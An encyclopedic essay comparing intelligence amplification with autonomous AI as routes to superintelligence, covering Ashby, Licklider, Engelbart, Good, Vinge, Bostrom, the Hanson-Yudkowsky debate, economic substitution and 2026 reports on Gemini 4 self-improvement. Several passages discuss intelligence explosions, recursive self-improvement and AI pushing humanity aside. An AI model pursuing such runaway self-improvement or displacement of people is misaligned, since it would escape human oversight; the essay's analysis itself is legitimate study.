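# Intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence as routes to superintelligence, and what economists know about their effects

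## What intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence mean

Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising what a human mind can do while the human still sets the goals and judges the results. It can use external tools, brain-computer interfaces, or changes to the body. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broader project of building machines that do things people need intelligence to do. Many of these machines work alongside people. AI becomes an alternative to IA when it is autonomous, meaning that it does cognitive work without a human doing any of the thinking.

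Intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence might each lead to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025). He doesn't specify what the mind is made of, so an altered human brain could qualify as well as a computer. People who expect such minds disagree about which route will produce them first and which would change the economy more. They disagree partly about facts and partly because writers have used "intelligence amplification" for different things since the 1950s.

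### From Ashby to Vinge

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Intelligence Amplification*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association IEEE, dates his "amplifying intelligence" to a 1956 textbook and places him at the start of a tradition in which people do the thinking and use machines as tools. But the design Ashby set out in his paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, does not fit that tradition well.

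Ashby argued that looking for cleverer people would achieve little, because few had scored above 150 on IQ tests and nobody above 200. He also thought it would be a mistake to breed them. The Romans could have bred stronger slaves, he wrote, but physical power became abundant only when Watt turned to the power latent in nature. A workman of Ashby's day had a thousand horsepower at his disposal and about a tenth of one in his muscles, and the same ratio applied to the mind would give an IQ of a million.

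Ashby treated intelligence as selection. The hard part is picking the right answer, since even a child who doodles for long enough will write down every equation there is. He showed that a small selection can set off a large one. For example, a man who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, meaning a single yes-or-no choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others, which is a selection of 15.6 bits (2^15.6 is about 50,000). Ashby wanted to do the same for society. People would name the conditions they want, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a machine would reject arrangements until it found one that was stable under those conditions.

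In Ashby's scheme, the human picks a goal and the machine does nearly everything else. He had sketched what would now be called an autonomous AI, but he called it an amplifier. The term is still sometimes used in his sense. *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, includes as an example a chess program that learns to make better decisions than its programmer.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave people a much larger share of the work. In 1957 Licklider, an American psychologist, tried to record what he did during his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparation, such as finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and explaining to an assistant how to plot them. Once the graphs existed, the answer was often obvious in seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of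 labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from two similar arrangements. One was the "mechanically extended man", whose machines only lengthen his reach or sharpen his sight. The other was the half-finished automatic system, in which the remaining staff do whatever the engineers failed to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped". Although his paper is one of the founding texts of IA, Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though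 he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the fullest account of a person-plus-tools system in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. It lists four means by which a culture extends its members' basic abilities: artefacts (physical objects, including computers), language, methodology and training. Engelbart aimed to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their artefacts, language and methodology. He at first rejected Ashby's term because he was not trying to make people cleverer. He later accepted it on the understanding that the system's intelligence is amplified while the person's native intelligence does not change.

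To show how much tools matter, his group tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, the letters had to be larger if the writer hurried, and the arm tired. Engelbart argued that if people had never had a neater instrument, record-keeping, commerce and long written arguments would all have developed differently, even with the same brains. He also imagined a better tool, a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. A small change in a basic capability affects many of the more complex ones that depend on it. A writer who can easily rearrange text can start with a disorderly first draft, then keep more elaborate files, then attempt more complicated arguments.

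The founding text of autonomous AI is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that is still in use and that includes people only as a standard of comparison. He expected such a machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Because designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, he argued that it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

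The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put the two routes side by side. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, names four means by which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
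- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the second and third routes IA, which he thought would be easier than pure AI. He listed biology, the fourth, separately, though it also counts as IA under the broader definition. His grouping has a logic, because the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware and the fourth does not. Slower progress in chips would therefore delay both AI and most of IA. He also expected work on AI to find uses in IA, and work on IA to find uses in AI.

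### Three kinds of amplification

External tools and organisation are the oldest kind of intelligence amplification, and the only kind most people already use. The tools range from writing and arithmetic to search engines and AI assistants. Organisation is included because this kind covers Engelbart's "methodology", and Vinge also wanted networks that would make a team more effective than its individual members. Neither tools nor organisation require altering the brain, and an adult can take up a new tool in an afternoon.

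A brain–computer interface connects the brain directly to a computer. Non-invasive versions read brain activity from outside the skull, for example through electrodes on the scalp. Invasive versions use surgically implanted electrodes, which give sharper readings but risk infection, bleeding and brain damage. Most interfaces only record and interpret brain activity, but "bi-directional" ones can also stimulate the brain. Erler and Müller describe the technology's main purpose as medical, such as letting paralysed people operate a tablet, a wheelchair or a speech synthesiser.

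Helping a patient and amplifying a healthy mind are very different engineering problems. Vinge roughly estimated that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who can otherwise only pick from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and placed a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding such a channel to those the brain already has would be harder still.

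Biological enhancement changes the body itself, through drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. Embryo selection relies on a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. If parents using in vitro fertilisation have several embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of each and computes its score, and the parents choose the one with the highest score to implant. The prediction has a wide margin of error, and the child takes about two decades to become a working adult, but any gain is part of the person and needs no device.

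### A test for telling them apart

Three questions sort most cases: who sets the goal, who does the thinking, and what remains when somebody takes the machine away.

A human can set the goal in either IA or AI, so the first question distinguishes them less than it seems to. IA requires a human to set the goal, but a human also set the goal for Ashby's machine, and people assign tasks to today's AI agents.

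Whether a system amplifies human intelligence depends partly on who does the thinking. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) points out that measures of augmentation based on the ratio of machine work to human work break down when the machine does virtually all the cognitive work, because there is no human left to augment. People can also take part without being augmented. A newspaper once applied the label "intelligence augmentation" to an online game in which strangers typed keywords for pictures and so taught Google's image search what the pictures showed. Van Gelder, a former academic philosopher working on reasoning software, objected that the game made the computer system smarter, not the players, and proposed calling this "intelligence exploitation".

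The third question draws on a distinction from education research. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separate effects *with* a technology, which last while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes in the person that remain afterwards. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) insist in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a drop in performance without the tool does not prove that the tool did harm. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, but her skill may be unchanged. The test is whether she still understands the problem and could carry on with it.

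| Case | Who sets the goal | Who does the thinking | What remains without the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's calculator | The engineer | The engineer, apart from the arithmetic | The same plan, carried out more slowly | IA |
| A chatbot used by an analyst | The analyst | Both | An analyst who can still argue her case, if she did the judging | IA, on that condition |
| An AI agent that works alone for a day | Whoever assigned the task | The agent | An assignment with no work done on it | Autonomous AI |
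| An embryo chosen by polygenic score | The adult it becomes | That adult | Everything | IA |

Erler and Müller observe that the calculator does not improve anyone's mathematical ability but relieves the user of the need to do the mathematics. They therefore distinguish enhancement proper, which changes how a person functions, from a wider category that also includes useful tools. Whether a tool amplifies or replaces a person also depends on how the task is defined. The calculator does the whole job if the job is to multiply two numbers, and it amplifies the engineer only because multiplication is a small part of designing a bridge. Similarly, the agent's day of work might be one step in a project that a person directs for a year. Anybody who claims that AI "amplifies" or "replaces" people should therefore say which task they mean.

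Whether a chatbot amplifies intelligence depends on how a person uses it. An analyst might write a draft, ask the model for the strongest objections, check them and revise. Her colleague might paste in the question and forward the answer. Both use the same model, but only the analyst is amplifying her own intelligence. Giving the colleague a more capable model would not by itself change that. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which a human–AI pair performed well but did no better than its better member working alone. It concludes that amplification depends on how human and machine are coupled, because no adjustment of the other settings produced real amplification while the basic way of interacting was held fixed. The people were simulated, so the result shows what can happen but not how often it does.

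Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-examined a mathematics classroom experiment that tested two forms of generative AI. Unrestricted help raised pupils' practice scores and seemed to lower their scores in a later exam without AI, although that drop is uncertain after accounting for the small number of groups in the trial. A tutor designed to guide pupils also raised practice scores a good deal, but made no detectable difference to exam scores. They also cite a study in which people who had practised writing with AI wrote better afterwards without it.

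### The economists' terms

Economists rarely ask whether a technology makes anyone more intelligent. Their closest term to IA is "augmentation", which means technology that makes people more productive in tasks they keep or gives them new tasks. A powered hoist augments a warehouse worker, who can move more boxes, and a drone augments a building inspector who learns to fly it. Augmentation is defined by what a worker can produce rather than what a mind can do, so it includes tools like the hoist that don't make anyone more intelligent. Conversely, a successful memory drug would be IA, but an economist would probably record its effect as a rise in human capital rather than as augmentation.

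Human capital means the skills, knowledge and abilities that make a person productive. A nurse who learns to read ultrasound scans has added to her human capital. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. A baker who goes from 20 loaves an hour to 30 has become 50 per cent more productive, whether the increase came from training, a better oven or greater intelligence.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that firms use, divided by the percentage change in relative price that caused it. If software becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to staff, and firms respond by using 5 per cent more software per employee, the elasticity is 0.5.

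It matters greatly whether this number is above or below 1. If a laboratory's output *Y* depends equally on analysis *A* and experiments *E*, a standard formula is *Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ equals 1 minus 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. If the laboratory starts with one unit of each and increases analysis tenfold, output rises by about 80 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. Even unlimited analysis could only double output in this case, because the number of experiments limits it. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase multiplies output by more than four, and further analysis can raise it without limit.

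Here the two inputs are machine analysis and human judgement. If the elasticity of substitution between them is low, a shortage of good judgement soon limits what cheap machine analysis can add, and amplifying the people who supply that judgement becomes very valuable. If the elasticity is high, more machine analysis can make up for the shortage.

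## The case that amplified humans will drive economic change

Advocates of intelligence amplification hold that people with better tools or better brains could transform the economy before machines can operate without human help. Most of the case comes from three writers. Vinge argued that improving people is easier than building a mind from scratch. Engelbart worked out how a team could use its own tools to build better ones. James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, argued that more intelligence brings so much wealth and power that rival firms and states will pursue it whether or not anyone thinks they should.

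### Vinge's easier road

Vinge argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can test new designs, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can test ideas in their heads by asking "what if". He expected greater-than-human minds to speed up progress by a similar amount, partly because they could create still more capable minds. He called this event the Singularity, and said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This part of his argument applies equally to computers and improved humans.

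Vinge thought it very likely that IA was "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than AI, though most people who imagine such minds picture an AI project. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems by giving people sight, language and a working grasp of the everyday world, so an engineer who builds on a person has to supply only what is missing. An engineer who starts from scratch must first work out what human minds are, and then build a machine that matches them.

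Vinge added that amplification was already under way. He argued that whenever people get better at finding or sharing information, they have in some sense exceeded their natural intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. Most developers of such tools did not recognise their work as IA, but they did not need to, because commercial value was reason enough to do it. Firms were already putting a lot of effort into portable access to computers and networks, for example.

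He suggested several projects that would push this further. Programmers could take problems normally left to machines, such as finding the maximum of a complicated function, and add displays and controls that let people use their intuition. Decision-support systems could take guidance from their users as well as inform them. The office networks he wanted for teams would create a "combination organism", in which each member's expertise counts and egos get in the way less. He also wanted tournaments to admit human–computer chess teams. But he thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. System administrators already depended on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and he doubted that they could have managed the complexity of the computer systems of the day without it.

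The argument's weakest step is its assumption that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. Vinge himself imagined researchers whose machine unexpectedly becomes intelligent and who protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If a machine can become intelligent this way, its builders don't have to work out what humans are, and the head start evolution gave humans matters much less.

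Better access to information also falls far short of a superhuman mind. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different and greater kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach a human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The same question applies to people with search engines. Most tools make their users faster, which may matter a great deal to an economy. But Vinge expected strong superhumanity to involve minds that communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allows.

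Vinge had hoped to show that IA was also the safer route, but admitted that he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Even if the internet and all of humanity became superintelligent together, the result could look like a nightmare. Vinge was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

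A later essay, *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), extends the doubt to biology. Alignment here means making a new mind's goals fit its creators' goals. The essay considers producing enhanced humans on a large scale, which would require a practically unlimited supply of laboratory-made eggs and sperm, artificial wombs, and very cheap, reliable gene sequencing. If strong amplification arrives this way, its advocates cannot assume that the enhanced people will be safe just because they are human.

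### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Vinge explained why IA might be easy to start, and Engelbart had already proposed a way to keep it going. He wanted people to understand complex problems faster or better, and to gain a useful understanding of situations they previously couldn't make sense of. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, a history of his work, describes his aim as a new category of computer applications "for augmentation not automation".

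Douglas Engelbart's reason for working on how people solve problems was economic in spirit. An invention usually helps with one kind of task, but a better way of solving problems helps with nearly all of them. *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, published on the website devoted to his work, calls this problem "the grand challenge of grand challenges". If some teams learned to work dramatically better, every other team with an important task could learn from them, whether in a company, a government or a group of nations.

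Bootstrapping starts with a team that develops tools for difficult intellectual work. Developing those tools is itself difficult intellectual work, so the team can be its own first users. Suppose they write a better text editor. They use it to write and document their next program, finish sooner, and spend the time saved on improving the editor again. If each round made the team 10 per cent faster at the next one, ten rounds would make it 2.6 times as fast. Bootstrapping therefore depends on each tool helping the team build the next one, because gains that only help with other work do not compound.

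Engelbart got funding for a research centre and led a skilled team for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the team's work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included interactive text, video conferencing, email, hypertext (the linked text on which the web later relied) and a mouse, which the public had never seen. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. His inventions spread around the world, but his team never became extraordinarily productive.

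### Miller's argument from wealth and rivalry

Engelbart needed sponsors who shared his vision, but Miller argues in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that ordinary self-interest is enough. He reasons that intelligence produces prosperity, that there are several independent ways to increase intelligence, and that economic and military competition will push somebody to pursue at least one of them.

*James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013) lists several scenarios from Miller's book, one of which links intelligence to prosperity most clearly. In it, companies develop drugs to fight Alzheimer's disease and armies want drugs that keep soldiers alert. As a side effect, the drugs raise the IQ of everybody who takes them, which adds a percentage point to world economic growth. An extra point a year for forty years would make the world economy nearly 50% larger than it would otherwise have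 been. In another scenario, technology offsets the damage that poor surroundings do to people's thinking, and inequality falls worldwide. These scenarios describe what Miller thinks could happen, but they don't establish how much a point of IQ is worth.

In *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, his own summary of the book, Miller names faster computer chips and cheaper gene sequencing as the two main paths. He adds smart drugs, brain training, brain implants and neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. His genetic argument concerns mutational load, the slightly harmful mutations that everybody carries. Natural selection keeps harmful variants rare, so a very rare variant is more likely to do harm than good. Miller expects that parents who could edit such variants out of an embryo would have children more intelligent than anyone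 who has ever lived.

Having many paths makes success more likely, provided they are independent. For illustration, if five such paths each had a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 83 per cent. But the paths share obstacles. Scientists' limited understanding of the brain holds back drugs, implants and brain training, and a single public backlash could stop both embryo editing and implants. The argument also does not favour IA over AI. Miller lists faster chips because he expects computers that master programming and chip design to undergo an intelligence explosion, so the path that succeeds could be AI.

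Miller thinks rivalry will prevent anyone from holding back. Vinge had argued that automation gives such a competitive advantage that banning it merely ensures somebody else gets it first. Miller applies this argument to people: even if the United States rejected genetic enhancement on moral grounds, some other country would not, and no world body is strong enough to stop it. If eight-year-olds regularly mastered calculus in China and nowhere else, he writes, the United States would almost certainly do whatever it took to raise the IQ of its own next generation.

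The host of the blog that published Miller's summary doubted that enhanced children would dominate everybody else. Many graduates of elite universities choose money and leisure, and many gifted mathematicians want only a life of research. A country that tried to raise eight-year-olds who love calculus might get contemplative adults who take little interest in its ambitions. This objection is stronger against the military half of the argument than the economic half, because other people could still profit from the mathematicians' theorems even if the country became no more powerful.

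The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, his review of the book, that Miller never says which paths he thinks likely or when any of them might succeed. Hanson also described an argument of Miller's that complicates the one about incentives. If investors expect an intelligence explosion to enrich or ruin everybody, whether or not they have invested, they have little reason to pay for the last steps towards it, and development might slow down just beforehand.

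Miller has since reviewed his predictions in a podcast interview with Khan. According to Khan, in *James Miller*, he was satisfied with what he had written about computing but disappointed by the modest advances in biological enhancement. They discussed whether the science or its governance was to blame. Rivalry between states had not yet produced the genetic race Miller described, so a strong incentive alone is evidently not enough.

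### Why Engelbart's team did not take over industry

Engelbart's project is the closest thing to a trial of the bootstrapping idea. In 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about why it had not gone further. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, runaway increase in a mind's abilities.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools often improve each other, but the bursts of progress usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history have greatly changed the growth rate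 of the world economy.

Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying it. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he understood before almost anyone else that computers were unusually good at improving computer tools, and he knew in detail what those tools would look like. Even so, his team displaced almost nothing. Hanson doubted that even seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

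Hanson was arguing against a prediction about AI. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to improve itself and take over the world if UberTool could not. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools, unlike such an AI, were not "recursive" enough, meaning that they did too little to improve the minds of the people developing them.

He illustrated this with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose that somebody runs it on itself and it becomes 20 per cent faster. In the same time it can now find slightly more improvements, so a second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent and a third to 24.8 per cent. The total never exceeds 25 per cent. In general, if a first gain *g* leads to a further gain of *k* times *g*, and that leads to *k* times as much again, the total is

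*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

In the compiler example, *g* is 20 per cent and *k* is 0.2. With the same first gain, a *k* of 0.5 would give a total gain of 40 per cent, and a *k* of 0.9 would give 200 per cent. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why *k* was low for Engelbart. One was that most thinking goes on in parts of the brain that nobody can observe by introspection or reach with a tool. Engelbart was right to praise cutting and pasting text, but if he thought that struggling with the typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's mental effort as it did, an expected improvement of 20 per cent would turn out to be 2 per cent, because the writer still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised its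 user's IQ by a point.

The other reason was that a small team does little of the work it depends on. Engelbart's group relied on outsiders for its chips and electricity. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 per cent. A gain that small is easily lost, since companies and universities routinely waste more than 10 per cent of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way.

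Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that a computer might give its user a 10 per cent advantage. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when every invention that gives people something new to improve can help everything else to grow. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant improvements were those people could reinvest in making still better tools, not gains in general office productivity. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. Neither of them measured *k*, the number needed to settle the disagreement.

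A reader of the original posts suggested that Engelbart had largely succeeded. The tool he foresaw was the whole of computing, including the internet and search engines. Engineers could hardly place two billion transistors on the next processor without the processors they already had, so tools were improving tools in a cycle across an entire industry instead of inside one laboratory.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that computer mice did take over the world, but in "a broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. He still thought that computers had improved people's thinking less than the Scientific Revolution had. The breadth and slowness of the change were decisive for his argument with Hanson, which was about whether one small group could outrun everybody else. They matter less to the economic case for IA, because amplified people have still changed the economy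 if millions of firms share the gains. On Hanson's account, computing had not by 2008 greatly raised the world's growth rate, as the rise of humans, farming and industry had. It may still have kept growth going, if the easier improvements were running out.

### What would have to be true

For IA to dominate, a great many people would have to use it. Making 100 million office workers 1 per cent more productive would add the work of a million people, whereas doubling the output of 1,000 researchers would add the work of only 1,000. Hanson's point about small insights also favours wide use, since more users find more of them. In a passage quoted in Hanson's review, Miller argues that a James Bond villain with a few henchmen on a private island would not out-invent all the world's weapons developers, and that a machine only slightly brighter than the great mathematician John von Neumann would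 not outpace humanity. By the same reasoning, a few dozen enhanced geniuses would probably not transform the economy on their own.

The evidence on how widely the benefits of amplification are shared is mixed. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) report that computers seem to have increased inequality between people with more and less education, but reduced it between people of higher and lower cognitive ability. Early research on generative AI shows larger productivity gains for less skilled workers. If that pattern lasts, tools at least need not produce Vinge's sinister elite, though Bigoni and colleagues leave open whether AI will ultimately narrow or widen differences in ability.

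Differences between countries may be harder to close. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, an essay on low- and middle-income countries, concludes that AI which augments knowledge workers is likely to benefit rich countries disproportionately. Such AI can do little where there are few knowledge workers to use it. Rich countries may limit it in other ways, such as a proposed New York state law that would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. In a chapter of *Augmented Intelligence* (Araya, ed., 2018), Miller predicts that biological and other enhancers will be more common in rich countries too.

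The gains would also have to accumulate. In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky generalised his objection to Engelbart and named "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its abilities to improve minds. His objection is strongest against external tools and weaker against biological enhancement, which changes the brain itself. But a better tool can be ready in a year, while an enhanced child takes about two decades to start work. Tools that made their makers 3 per cent better at toolmaking every year would double that ability in about 24 years, roughly the time one enhanced generation takes to grow up. The slow gains from biology would therefore have to be very large to beat modest but compounding gains from tools.

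Finally, machines would have to remain complements to people, with better machines making human thinking more valuable. The position's advocates doubted that this would last. Licklider expected machines eventually to do most of the thinking alone. Vinge foresaw automation taking over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did anything truly productive. In one of Miller's scenarios, billions of cheap AIs push wages down to almost nothing while investors grow rich. In his interview with Khan, he put the chance that AI will push humanity aside at 90 per cent.

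Strong feedback and lasting complementarity are also hard to combine. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's gains faded because people still had to do most of the work of improving the tools. Engineers can strengthen the feedback by automating more of that work, but this leaves less for the amplified human to do, and a tool that did all of it would be an autonomous AI.

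## The case that autonomous machines will overtake amplified humans

Engelbart's team had to think of and build every improvement to its tools. A machine that could do both alone would not have to wait for people, which is the main reason many writers expect machines to overtake amplified humans. Good made this argument in 1965. Bostrom later described what computers can do that brains cannot, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies and an outside evaluator tried to measure whether machines had begun to improve themselves in this way.

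### Good's argument in steps

Good made his argument in a few sentences. Written out in full, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can in turn make an improvement at least as large as the one that produced it.
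5. Machine intelligence therefore grows explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two if the first machine is the best that people can design, because a better designer should be able to improve on it. Good never stated step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls it the "proportionality thesis" and considers it the key issue. Without that step, the process can stall, as it does in Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that optimises itself.

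These steps don't require a computer, since a sufficiently enhanced biologist could also find ways to enhance the next generation of biologists. People who argue that machines will overtake amplified humans must also show that machines would go through the steps faster or gain more from each one.

Yudkowsky argues that people have used the gains from farming, science and computing to improve almost everything except their own brains. They could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic procedures those neurons follow. An AI could in principle make all three kinds of change to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. Biological enhancement would give people some of the same options, but much more slowly.

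### What computers can do that brains cannot

The most obvious advantage of machines is speed. Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A mind that ran a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. But a machine mind may gain less speed than its components do, because a computer may need many operations to do the work of one neuron. A fast mind would also still have to wait for the results of experiments.

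The ability to copy machine intelligences may matter more to an economy. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Bostrom pointed out that a new copy of a machine intelligence starts with everything its predecessors had learned. The first may be very expensive to develop, but each additional copy costs only the hardware and electricity to run it. A company with one excellent artificial researcher could therefore run as many copies of it as its computers could support.

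Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds three advantages. Engineers can edit software, test the result and restore the old version if the new one is worse, whereas a person has to live with a bad gene edit. A computer can be expanded to fill a warehouse, while the size of a brain is limited by the skull. Digital minds could also share memories directly, so that one copy learns a skill and the others load it, whereas people have to teach each other through speech and writing.

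Amplified humans can get some of these advantages. An engineer with a fast computer gets its speed for the calculations she gives it and its memory for the files she stores, but her own judgement is no faster than before, and nobody can copy it. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom also expected machines to have better architectures and learning algorithms. He thought these could be more important than raw speed, although they are harder to predict.

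### Why enhanced people would hasten the machines

Vinge thought amplification would be easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Bostrom's reply, in effect, is that engineers can copy evolution's solutions. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he described several ways programmers might build a thinking machine, such as borrowing a few principles from the brain without fully understanding it, or using massive computing power as a partial substitute for insight. He regretted that these methods could succeed without their users knowing what they had built, but they weaken the claim that people must understand minds before they can build one.

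Bostrom called human enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to *machine* superintelligence. He thought machines would overtake even enhanced people, because the physical limits on computers are far higher than those on any brain. Smarter people would bring that day forward by making faster progress in computer science. He still favoured enhancing people first, since a more competent generation could engineer and oversee the transition better. He also accepted that biology alone could produce a weak form of superintelligence.

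Autonomous machines seem likely to overtake amplified humans whether enhancement is slow or fast. If it is slow, unenhanced people will probably build the machines first, and if it is fast, enhanced people will build them sooner. The argument depends on enhanced people wanting to build such machines. A generation clever enough to build a superintelligence might also see good reasons to wait, and might be better at getting everyone else to wait.

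Bostrom was much less sure about dates. In 2009 he wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent and might take decades or centuries. In 2014 he cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. He called that estimate not entirely crazy, and said he had no strong opinion of his own.

### Months against decades

A self-improving process can be slow even if each gain leads to another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows as long as *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, exceeds 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons emitted immediately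 had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky uses the uranium example only to show that the same *k* can mean very different speeds, depending on how long each round takes. For embryo selection or gene editing, a round lasts twenty years or more, because the children must grow up before they can improve the method. Even if the gains from embryo selection are as large as Carl Shulman and Bostrom have estimated, nobody can use them sooner than that.

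AI developers release models months or even weeks apart. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), but they were variants of one generation, not four rounds of self-improvement. If a full round took six months and made the machines 10 per cent more capable, they would be about 45 times as capable after forty rounds, or twenty years. Biological enhancement would have to achieve the same gain in a single round to keep up.

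The difference in timing is a strong argument against biological amplification but a weak one against tools, because developers can also improve tools within months. Drugs and implants for adults would also avoid the twenty-year wait, if anyone found ones that worked well enough. An advocate of autonomous AI has to argue instead that tools leave the person, the slowest part of the system, largely unchanged.

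### What Google reported

By late 2026, the argument about machines that improve machines had become partly a question of measurement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first of the four versions, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of the work with humans still involved.

*布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, quotes Google as writing that AI agents had become assistants that greatly raised efficiency. According to Google, the agents wrote most of the production code and fixed bugs, but people still had to review code changes before submission. An engineer can satisfy that rule by glancing at a change or by spending a day checking it, so the human share of the work could shrink a great deal without the rule changing.

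Google's leaders gave a different impression. 凤凰网 also reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said researchers and models were now building the next version together, and that the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. Vihan Jain, who leads that work at Google's AI division, DeepMind, wrote that teams refining new models had begun to ask for time on Argon instead of chips. On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

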